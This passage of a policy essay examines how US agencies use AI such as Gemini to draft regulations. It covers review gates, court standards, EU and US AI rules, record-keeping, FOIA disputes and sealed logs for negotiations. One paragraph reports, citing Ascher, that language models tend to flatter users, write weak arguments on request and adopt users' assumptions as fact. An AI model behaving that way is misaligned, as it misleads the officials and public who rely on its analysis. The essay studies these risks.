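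2. A task force of senior officials considers the request, and its leadership council or chair approves it.
3. A quality officer checks the draft's language and technical soundness, and the agency's chief counsel checks the law.
4. Five offices under the Secretary normally have seven days to comment or agree. The agency then has 14 days to deal with the comments.
5. The general counsel asks the Secretary for approval. Significant rules go on to the White House, and the others go straight to publication.

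Step 4 can take 21 of Zerzan's 30 days. The other nine would have to cover the drafting, the economic analysis, the quality and legal checks, and a task force that meets about once a month. Officials can finish early, and the task force's chair can waive the starting procedure, so a small rule could meet the target. But the April rule also directs agencies that lack data on the costs of a discretionary new regulation to commission studies, unless there is an urgent safety need. No agency can commission and complete a useful study in nine days, even if the draft is written quickly.

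Under the same rule, the general counsel has final authority on questions of law, and the assistant general counsel for regulation runs the review and submits drafts to the Secretary. As general counsel, Zerzan set the speed target, and Global Government Forum's *US transport department 'to use AI to draft regulations'* identifies Cohen as the assistant general counsel for regulation. The offices that promoted Gemini therefore also control the review of its drafts. That doesn't mean either office would approve an unlawful rule, but an official with no stake in the tool's success should certify the drafts.

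An AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) assigns part of the remaining responsibility. The chief data and AI officer monitors the models' accuracy. When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. The policy doesn't give that employee a minimum amount of time or the power to stop the rule, and it doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who wrote the prompt.

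It is hard to tell whether any of this has produced a rule. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule, which was unpublished at the time. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists proposals up to 14 September 2026 but doesn't mark any as drafted with AI. That rule may be among them, or the FAA may have dropped it.

Lawsuits over AI in federal rulemaking have so far sought information. Democracy Forward sued HUD, the White House budget office and two other agencies for records on how they use AI to cut regulations. Student Defense sued the Education Department over its alleged use of AI to read and answer public comments. Neither case is about a Transportation Department rule, so no court has yet had to decide whether a "good enough" rule is legally adequate.

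### White House review, public comment and the courts

Under US law, a draft rule may need further review after the Secretary approves it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews rules it has designated as significant. These include rules that have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, conflict with another agency's work, or raise new legal or policy issues.

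The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires the agency to publish its proposal, take comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. The department received 18 comments on its April rule and improved several details in response, but the main lines of the policy were already settled. For instance, the department agreed to publish the complaints it relies on when proposing a rule, or a summary of them. It kept a requirement to identify ten existing burdens for removal with each significant new regulation, because the president had ordered the requirement.

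The process took more than eleven months from proposal to final rule. Gemini's 20-minute draft would have saved time only before that period began.

Anyone with a sufficient stake can then challenge the final rule in court. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) summarises the standard as whether a rule is "reasonable and reasonably explained". Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, strongly opposes the department's plan, but the test he describes is well established. Judges will strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible.

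Courts have applied this to computer models for decades. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about power-plant pollution, a federal appeals court accepted modelling on conditions that included public access to the assumptions. It also insisted that "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer".

A language model makes those conditions harder to meet. An engineer can publish the equations of a pollution model, but tracing how current AI systems reach a conclusion is generally impossible, as an AI researcher points out in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. In the same report, former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes similar worries that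 AI will make agency decisions harder to defend.

### When the reason comes after the choice

Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and ignore better ones its lawyers think of later. They can also reject a reason that was never the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question early on and his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back.

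Officials took months of correspondence to invent that reason, which a language model could do in a minute. Suppose an official decides to repeal a braking rule for freight trains because the repeal will count towards a deregulation target, then asks Gemini to justify it. Gemini writes five pages about compliance costs and modern brakes. Even if every sentence is accurate, the five pages don't explain why the department repealed the rule. If a commenter then shows that the cost figures are out of date, nobody in the department can say whether that changes anything, because the figures played no part in the decision.

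Ascher's later essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), explains why models are prone to this. They tend to tell users what they want to hear, will probably write a weak but arguable case on request, and can start treating a user's assumption as fact as the conversation goes on. Ascher found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, under a system prompt that told it to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. That helps with misread statutes but much less with policy arguments, which are rarely so clearly wrong.

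The department could fairly reply that human lawyers have always written preambles after their bosses decided. Courts accept this, as long as the agency considered the reasons and adopted them before it issued the rule. They might accept a preamble drafted by Gemini on the same terms if the responsible official had checked the evidence and believed the argument. Ascher himself describes the claim that an agency can't lawfully rubber-stamp a model's output as reasonable but untested.

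It is safest for the decision-maker to write the main reason in a few sentences before anyone asks a model for a preamble. Staff can ask the model for the strongest objections before requesting the preamble, and the lawyer who reviews the text can see the prompt beside it, as Ascher recommends. A reviewer who sees the prompt "justify the repeal" knows that the text was written to defend the repeal. At the Transportation Department, the reviewer would have to see the prompt within seven days, because the policy has the system delete prompts after that.

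### Why late gates do not replace early ones

These later checks may not prevent a weak draft from doing harm. The people who carry them out see only the chosen candidate and none of the discarded ones. Even a commenter who thinks of a better idea may not get it adopted, because courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. A very different rule needs a new proposal and another round of comments. Judges can send a rule back, but they don't choose a better one, and they can act only if somebody has the standing and the money to sue.

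The department originally proposed that the April rule require an advance notice for its most expensive rules, such as those costing the economy $100 million or more a year. An advance notice asks for the public's views before a full proposal exists. A commenter objected that advance notices are of little use and cause delay. The final version lets the department publish a supplemental notice instead, which comes after the first proposal. Both give the public an extra chance to comment, but only the advance notice lets people influence the goals before software starts drafting.

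Reviewers late in the process can also check only so many drafts. An employee who produced a draft every 20 minutes would have 24 by the end of an eight-hour day. If five offices each had to review every draft, they would have 120 reviews to complete within a week. Ascher argues that an agency should generate no more drafts than people can properly check.

Agencies also use software to process public comments. According to SEJ, the Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. Counting supporters is of limited use because comments aren't votes. A letter from an engineer who has found a dangerous error can matter more than 10,000 messages of support, but a sentiment score would count it as one person opposed.

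Some rules skip a gate altogether. In a March 2026 letter, members of Congress complained that the government had listed a Transportation Department civil rights rule as a pending final rule without giving the public a chance to comment (Office of Rep. Simon, 2026). Their complaint was not about AI, but a badly drafted AI rule could take the same route. Diplomatic agreements have even fewer late gates. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts foreign affairs from notice and comment, and although a US treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, many international agreements are not treaties in that sense. Peace terms may therefore pass through only the early gates.

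### A bill that separates flagging from deciding

The House bill for a yearly AI review of federal rules is more cautious than the Transportation Department's plan because agencies keep the final decision. Its title is the Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act of 2026. FedScoop reports that Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced it, and that Republican senators had introduced a companion bill the year before.

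Under the bill, each agency would answer for what it adopts. The budget office, which would run the review, would answer for the tool and, in practice, for the shortlist of redundant and outdated rules. The bill is weakest on who answers for the criteria. A program can find two rules that repeat each other, but somebody has to define "outdated". A safety rule that has prevented accidents for 40 years could look outdated because nobody has needed to change it.

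The budget office would produce the list, and its regulatory office would later review any significant rule that an agency wrote in response. An agency that ignored the list would still need the regulatory office to approve its other rules, which would put pressure on the agency to follow the list. Naming one official outside the regulatory office to answer for the criteria would reduce that pressure.

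### What general AI law requires, and where it stops

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements would also make a good checklist for an agency reviewing draft policies.

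The EU AI Act rarely requires a human overseer for software that proposes policies or agreements. Its oversight rule, Article 14, covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drafting laws or regulations. The closest entry covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case, or that does similar work in alternative dispute resolution. Software that helps an arbitrator apply an existing water contract would probably count as high-risk if the ruling binds the parties. Software that suggests new terms for a peace agreement probably would not, because it proposes obligations instead of applying existing law. It is less clear whether a mediator's tool would count if it bases its proposals on each side's legal claims.

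The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A foreign ministry that used one tool for both ceasefires and fishing quotas could not rely on this exclusion, but Article 14 would apply only if the tool also matched an entry on the high-risk list. The duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

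A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice is more relevant to shortlists. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

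The same reasoning fits an office that scores 10,000 candidates for a minister who always picks from the top three. If the minister relies heavily on the ranking, the office has made much of the decision and should answer for it. But the SCHUFA ruling interprets individuals' right under EU data protection law not to be subject to solely automated decisions about them. A speed limit or a border treaty is not a decision about one person, so a citizen could not use the ruling to challenge the search that produced it.

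The US budget office's April 2025 memo M-25-21 sets the main rules on AI for federal agencies. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who run it and provide human oversight. According to the Transportation Department's restatement of the definition, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The definition isn't limited to decisions about individuals, so it could cover a general rule. An FAA safety rule would seem to fit if Gemini really did 80% to 90% of the work.

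But agencies classify their own uses of AI and can read "principal basis" narrowly. The National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) describes a pilot in which a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency uses generative AI to summarise public comments and draft replies. The agency says this use is not the principal basis for its decisions and is therefore not high-impact. The three uses it treats as or presumes to be high-impact all concern inspections, enforcement or investigations. An agency that applied this reasoning to each step of a rulemaking could use AI for every step without triggering the extra duties.

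| Text | Does it reach a general rule? | Does it reach a diplomatic agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not through drafting alone | Probably not, unless the tool applies existing law to a dispute. Purely military or security tools are outside the Act |
| SCHUFA ruling | No, because it protects individuals from automated decisions about them | No, for the same reason |
| Memo M-25-21 | Possibly, if the output is a principal basis for a rule that affects safety or rights | Seldom. The memo exempts national security systems, and a negotiator's choice may have several other bases |

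### Signing for what one controls

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) defines human review as complete when a responsible individual confirms that the output is correct, appropriate for its use and something they are willing to stand behind. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me", and be comfortable with that. Each proposed use of AI also needs a record of what people must check, who may check it and who gives final approval.

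This statement is better than a box marked "reviewed" because an honest person will hesitate to make such a commitment without reading the draft. It also adds little work, since the state lets many offices use an approval they already have, such as signing a document. But Oregon included the statement in an example of low-risk internal work, where the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong. Uses flagged as higher-risk need more detailed safeguards, and a statewide regulation should be treated as one of those uses.

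The main objection is that requiring a signature can shift blame onto someone with no real control. An employee with an hour to check a 200-page draft and a boss who wants it published on Friday can sign Oregon's statement but can't make it true. If the rule later fails, the department can name that employee to the press. The Transportation Department's policy has this weakness because it holds staff accountable for outcomes that AI helped produce without promising them the means to prevent bad ones. Bridget Dooling, a law professor quoted in the National Law Review article, calls the "human in the loop" an "impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public". Green makes a similar complaint about promises of oversight in general.

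People can also sign carelessly. The copy of the AI policy on the Transportation Department's website has a date in August 2026 at the top and the Secretary's signature at the bottom, just below an effective date of "JULY XX, 2026". Anyone who read the last page would have seen the placeholder, though it may be only an error in the posted copy.

The objection is a good argument against putting one signature at the end, where it covers everything that came before. It is weaker against separate signatures for the tool, the criteria, the shortlist and the adoption, because each person then vouches only for what they could change. Auditors already work in a similar way. They state what they examined, and they can sign with a reservation or refuse to sign. A reviewer of a draft rule could write:

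"I read the whole draft and checked every citation. I had 12 hours and the power to stop it. I did not check the cost model, which the chief economist signed for."

The reviewer's manager should sign a matching statement that the reviewer actually had the 12 hours and the power to stop the draft. If the reviewer had only one hour, the manager answers for that. A refusal to sign must also halt the draft until a named superior overrules it in writing and takes over responsibility. Under this system, Zerzan could still have decided that "good enough" was the right standard for a rule, but his name would have been on that decision, and the employee who proofread Gemini's draft would have answered only for the proofreading.

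## Keeping a record that outsiders can check

Signed statements are useful only if someone can later compare them with what happened. If the head of a panel signs a statement that the main cut removed 9,990 candidates under an agreed rule, an auditor needs the rule, the scores and at least some of the removed candidates to check it. The institution has to save this evidence while the search runs, because nobody can rebuild most of it afterwards.

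### What to keep

| What to keep | The question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Goals, limits and pass marks, with each change, its date and who requested it | Did someone move the pass mark after seeing which candidate would fail? |
| Prompts, including standing instructions built into the tool | What did officials ask for, and did the wording favour one answer? |
| Model version, settings and random seed | Did a software update change the results? |
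| Source data, with dates | Did the search rely on old or one-sided figures? |
| All candidates, or a reproducible sample | Did a better option exist? |
| Scores, before any averaging or colouring | How did the winner compare with the candidates the filter dropped? |
| Filter rules and cut-offs, in the order they ran | Which rule removed a given candidate, and who chose that rule? |
| An image of what the decision-maker saw | Which facts did the display stress or leave out? |
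| First judgements, overrides and reasons, with names and times | Who disagreed with the software, and what became of the objection? |

An agency can keep every draft text because storing them costs very little. Ten thousand drafts of 2,000 words each come to about 120 megabytes, which fits on any memory stick. River simulations produce far more data, but an agency can keep each strategy's settings and recalculate the rest, as long as it also keeps the model, the inflows and the random seed (the number that fixes the program's "random" choices). Recalculating doesn't work for a language model, because it may write something different next time and the supplier may withdraw it. An agency that can keep only a sample should draw it at random once the pool is final, so that nobody can choose rejected proposals that make the shortlist look better.

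It is easy to forget to save an image of the screen. Software redraws a chart from the current data and cut-offs, so the heatmap a minister saw may look different when an auditor opens it a year later.

The agency also has to settle these points with its supplier. Mondaq's *Ephemerality And Managing Records In The Age Of AI* warns that many AI tools keep prompts and outputs no longer than necessary, and that suppliers often hold what remains in a form the customer doesn't control. The US Transportation Department's system deletes prompts after seven days, but people can generally sue over a federal rule for six years after it first harms them.

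### What one surviving prompt revealed

A court case from May 2026 shows how much a single prompt can matter. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts how two DOGE staff members pasted descriptions of hundreds of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged one project because it was about a book that "explores a Black-led project". The government went on to cancel more than 1,400 grants.

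The government argued that the exchange had only provided context for the decisions. The court disagreed because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as its reasons. It found the cancellations unconstitutional. Without the prompt, the judge would have had only a list of cancelled grants and the officials' account of why they chose them. The case concerned individual grants, but a prompt that sets the criteria for a rule would be the same kind of evidence, which gives officials a motive not to keep their prompts.

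### When AI material counts as a federal record

The Federal Records Act requires US agencies to preserve adequate documentation of their decisions. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees this duty, issued a memo titled *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under the memo, using AI does not by itself create a federal record. An agency has to consider whether it used the AI material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, built it into its systems, controlled it, or needs it for business or legal reasons. The memo doesn't specify how many of these factors are enough and leaves the decision mainly to each agency.

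The memo's examples involve an employee using a chatbot to research, summarise, draft or revise. None involves a search that generates thousands of candidates, so applying the memo to such a search takes some guesswork.

It is uncertain whether a discarded candidate counts as a record. The National Archives lists results that an agency never acts on as likely non-records, and treats some uncirculated preliminary drafts the same way. A candidate that nobody opened seems to fit, but the agency arguably relied on it, because the software compared it with the others before dropping it and the shortlist depends on that comparison. The case for calling it a record is much stronger if a panel reads the candidate as part of a sample of discards and circulates its findings.

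A prompt that sets criteria is probably a record if someone saved it. The memo's list of likely records includes prompts that staff save in an agency system and use for official purposes. It also includes code written by or for an agency, which would probably cover criteria built into a tool like SweetREX. It is less clear whether a prompt is a record if an official types it into a commercial chatbot and never saves it. The official relied on the prompt, which is a reason to treat it as a record, but under the memo, an agency has not necessarily "received" AI material that only the chatbot company retains.

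A reviewer's override is almost certainly a record once it is on a shared form, because colleagues read it and the agency acts on it. A doubt that the reviewer jots down and never circulates is probably a personal file. The explanations that HUD's guide calls a "note to self" are harder to classify, because staff type them into a shared spreadsheet but the drafters may never use them.

Even if these items count as records, they may not be kept for long. An agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, meaning one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. It could describe a discarded candidate as a step towards the shortlist, or an override as a step towards the draft rule. The general schedule that allows this excludes records needed as evidence of decision-making, which should protect the override and the criteria, but the agency is again the first to judge whether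 a record is needed.

### Can an agency avoid scrutiny by not saving anything?

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use. Marcum (2026), in a social media post, reads the memo as covering prompts only if agencies keep them on their own systems, and adds that the public seems to have had no chance to comment on the policy. That reading is a little stricter than the memo's text, which treats whether a prompt is kept on agency systems as one factor among several. In practice it may be close to correct, because prompts that were never saved can't be inspected.

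The National Archives also has a reasonable case for letting officials discard some prompts. Officials have never had to file every rough note, and making them keep every idle question to a chatbot would make the important prompts harder to find. In one of its scenarios, an employee explores topics for a white paper, changes the subject and never uses the answers, so little would be lost by deleting them.

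The memo is weakest where the AI does more than help one person think. An official search has a budget and a purpose, and it affects what the decision-maker can choose, so its prompts are closer to a formula than to rough notes. An agency can remove most of the doubt by declaring before the search that it needs every item in the table above for its legal or business purposes. Under the memo, the agency should then treat those items as federal records.

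A large organisation could conceivably keep more. A US Army memo, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), requires the owners of AI systems to capture prompts, outputs and successive versions, and to retain all user interactions as official records. The memo is an order, so it isn't evidence that anyone has complied. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* lists prompts, parameters and source data as common examples of AI records, provided they meet the state's definition of a record.

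### What Democracy Forward obtained

In the United States, outsiders usually have to request a record under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which has its own test and exemptions, so keeping a record doesn't mean that they can see it.

Democracy Forward, a legal organisation critical of the Trump administration, has sent dozens of requests about AI to more than fifteen agencies. It asked for prompts, outputs, source code, test results, staff guidance and privacy assessments, which cover much of the table above. It first sued HUD and the State Department, in a complaint dated 27 June 2025. Democracy Forward's *FOIA Lawsuit* describes the case as covering several uses of AI, including flagging visa holders over their social media posts.

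The second case concerns deregulation records. According to Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* (2025), Democracy Forward requested them in June and July 2025 and sued HUD and three other agencies on 1 October, alleging that they had failed to respond. The agencies filed OPM's *Answer* (2026) on 30 January 2026, about seven months after the first request, and denied every allegation they did not specifically admit. Such denials are routine and give no reason for withholding a particular document.

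Outsiders did get some useful material. FedScoop reports that HUD released the SweetREX slides. HUD also released Langmack's instructions to staff. The General Services Administration released a February 2025 guide that told agencies to use AI to sort new documents by the administration's priorities. However, Democracy Forward says the Department of Veterans Affairs has not disclosed which AI tools it used to repeal guidance, how staff prompted them or what safeguards it had.

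These documents show how officials planned the work, but not how it went. They contain no prompts from a completed search, no set of rejected recommendations and no count of overrides. The software had already processed 1,083 sections by the time the public could read the SweetREX slides.

HUD also withheld over 100 documents about how the DOGE team used AI to identify regulations to change, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. HUD cited FOIA's Exemption 5, which protects candid discussion before a decision. The foundation objects that HUD is stretching the exemption to cover employees' exchanges with AI, and notes that agencies may release such material even when the exemption applies. Democracy Forward has yet to receive a meaningful response to most of its requests.

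### "No responsive records"

A similar request to the Environmental Protection Agency produced even less. *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (PEER, 2026) reports that the environmental whistleblower group PEER and the Free Information Group asked on 5 March 2026 for records on the agency's use of AI, including in screening seven chemicals. The agency reported finding two kinds of record, its inventory of AI uses and its final impact assessments for high-impact tools, and withheld the assessments as deliberative. The groups announced their appeal on 15 September.

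It is odd to treat a final assessment as part of a deliberation, though the agency could reply that the assessment informed a later decision to use the tool. The agency reported no records for 13 other categories. The requesters can't tell whether staff wrote nothing down, the agency didn't regard what they wrote as records, or its search missed the records.

National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* found no reported federal appeals decision squarely on whether FOIA covers chat logs. Under existing law, material is an agency record only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that browser histories on government computers were not agency records, partly because the agencies never used them and employees largely decided whether to delete them. A prompt used to write a rule is more likely to qualify,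 especially if the agency can export it. But the test gives agencies a reason to leave their logs with employees or suppliers, because having less control over the logs weakens a requester's case.

Public access to officials' AI conversations can vary widely with state law. In Washington, a reporter obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations and found that many AI-written documents lacked the label that state guidelines require. In Pennsylvania, the governor's office refused a similar request, calling the chats personal working papers and "internal, predecisional deliberations", and the state's open records office largely agreed early in 2026. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) points out that the state lets staff use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews, so almost everything the software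 writes could count as a draft and be exempt from disclosure. Outsiders would then be unable to check the human review because the state had promised it.

### Calls for disclosure in rulemaking

A group that waits for a FOIA response may miss the comment period, so some campaigners want agencies to disclose their AI use along with the proposed rule. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* bases its argument on the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts have long read as requiring agencies to reveal the critical facts behind a proposal and the assumptions of any computer model. His organisation submitted a public comment asking one agency eleven questions about the product, its training data, the prompts, the outputs, what staff did with the outputs, how staff checked them, and whether outsiders took part.

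An agency that kept the record described above could answer most of these questions quickly. Because the questions suit a single draft better than a search, someone commenting on a proposal produced by a search should also ask for the scores, the filter rules and what the decision-maker saw.

Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025) reports a demand for "detailed disclosure" of any AI use in the repeal of greenhouse gas rules. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking but expects agencies to use it anyway, so it recommends ways to limit the harm. In its September appeal, PEER asks for one specific set of documents.

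Agencies have mostly given their reasons for secrecy in refusals to particular requests, so readers have to piece together the general case. The best argument concerns candour, since officials who expect to see every clumsy question in a newspaper may stop testing their ideas or move to a private account where no records are kept. Ascher also concedes that current disclosure rules may not cover every way an agency could use AI, though he thinks agencies probably still owe a reasoned reply to comments that ask for disclosure.

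The need for candour is a good reason to protect an employee's exploratory chats, but a weak one for withholding the prompt, filter and scores that produced an official shortlist, because the agency acted on them. An agency could publish these with the proposed rule and still keep its lawyers' emails private. Commenters would then learn how the agency narrowed its options while they could still ask it to reconsider.

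### When publishing scores would damage a negotiation

Records of peace talks and water treaties need different treatment because they can reveal what a party would accept. In the earlier example with a status quo of 20, the decision-maker would accept anything up to 80. A proposer who doesn't know this might offer 60 to be safe. A proposer who has read the leaked scores will offer 80, which leaves the decision-maker 20 points worse off.

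Removing the scores before publication may not hide a party's limit. If the log shows that the software kept an offer of 80 and dropped 81 because the party would refuse it, any reader can work out the limit. A list of candidates in order of predicted acceptance reveals nearly as much.

US law does little to help outsiders check these records. FOIA exempts classified information. Records kept by the president's own staff fall under the Presidential Records Act, which the Justice Department declared unconstitutional in April 2026, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's assault on public records* (2026). Negotiators would therefore have to agree on their own arrangement, and they have three main choices.

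| Arrangement | What it allows | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure after signature | Anyone can examine the search | The chance to fix an error before the terms bind, and secrecy in the next round of talks |
| A cleared reviewer | Someone independent can find errors before signature | Public checking, since outsiders must trust the reviewer |
| A sealed log | Anyone can later confirm that nobody altered the entries | Any outside check until the seal opens |

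Disclosing the log after signature works best for a final settlement. Many agreements lead to further talks, though, and the counterpart will then know how much more the government would have conceded last time. The government's opponents at home will also read the log.

A cleared reviewer can see the scores and the rejected candidates while the terms are still being negotiated. If the tool holds estimates for every party, each party should have a say in choosing the reviewer. The reviewer could then publish a short statement saying how many candidates the search produced, whether the filter followed the agreed rule, and whether anyone changed a party's minimum during the talks. The statement would not reveal what any party's minimum was. But a reviewer can leak information or grow too close to the negotiators, and a government may refuse to let an outsider see its assessments.

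A sealed log can use a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even a comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and working back from the fingerprint to the file is not practical. The negotiating team publishes each entry's fingerprint on the day it makes the entry and keeps the entry itself secret. When the team releases the entry years later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

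Short entries are easy to guess from their fingerprints. If an entry contains only a score from 0 to 10, an outsider can compute all 11 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before computing its fingerprint. Giving each entry its own fingerprint also lets the team open the entry on prisoner exchanges, for example, while keeping the one on territory sealed.

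Outsiders can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete. Someone could run an extra search on another laptop and enter only the result they liked. If the software numbers every run, outsiders can see gaps, but only for runs on that software. A team could also lose the file, although the published fingerprint would show that it had existed.

For a contested agreement, the parties should use both the reviewer and the sealed log. Before signature, the reviewer can check that the log matches what the negotiators used, and the fingerprints let later readers check that nobody has changed it since. The parties should set the date for opening the log in the agreement, because after signature whoever has the most to hide will want to postpone it.
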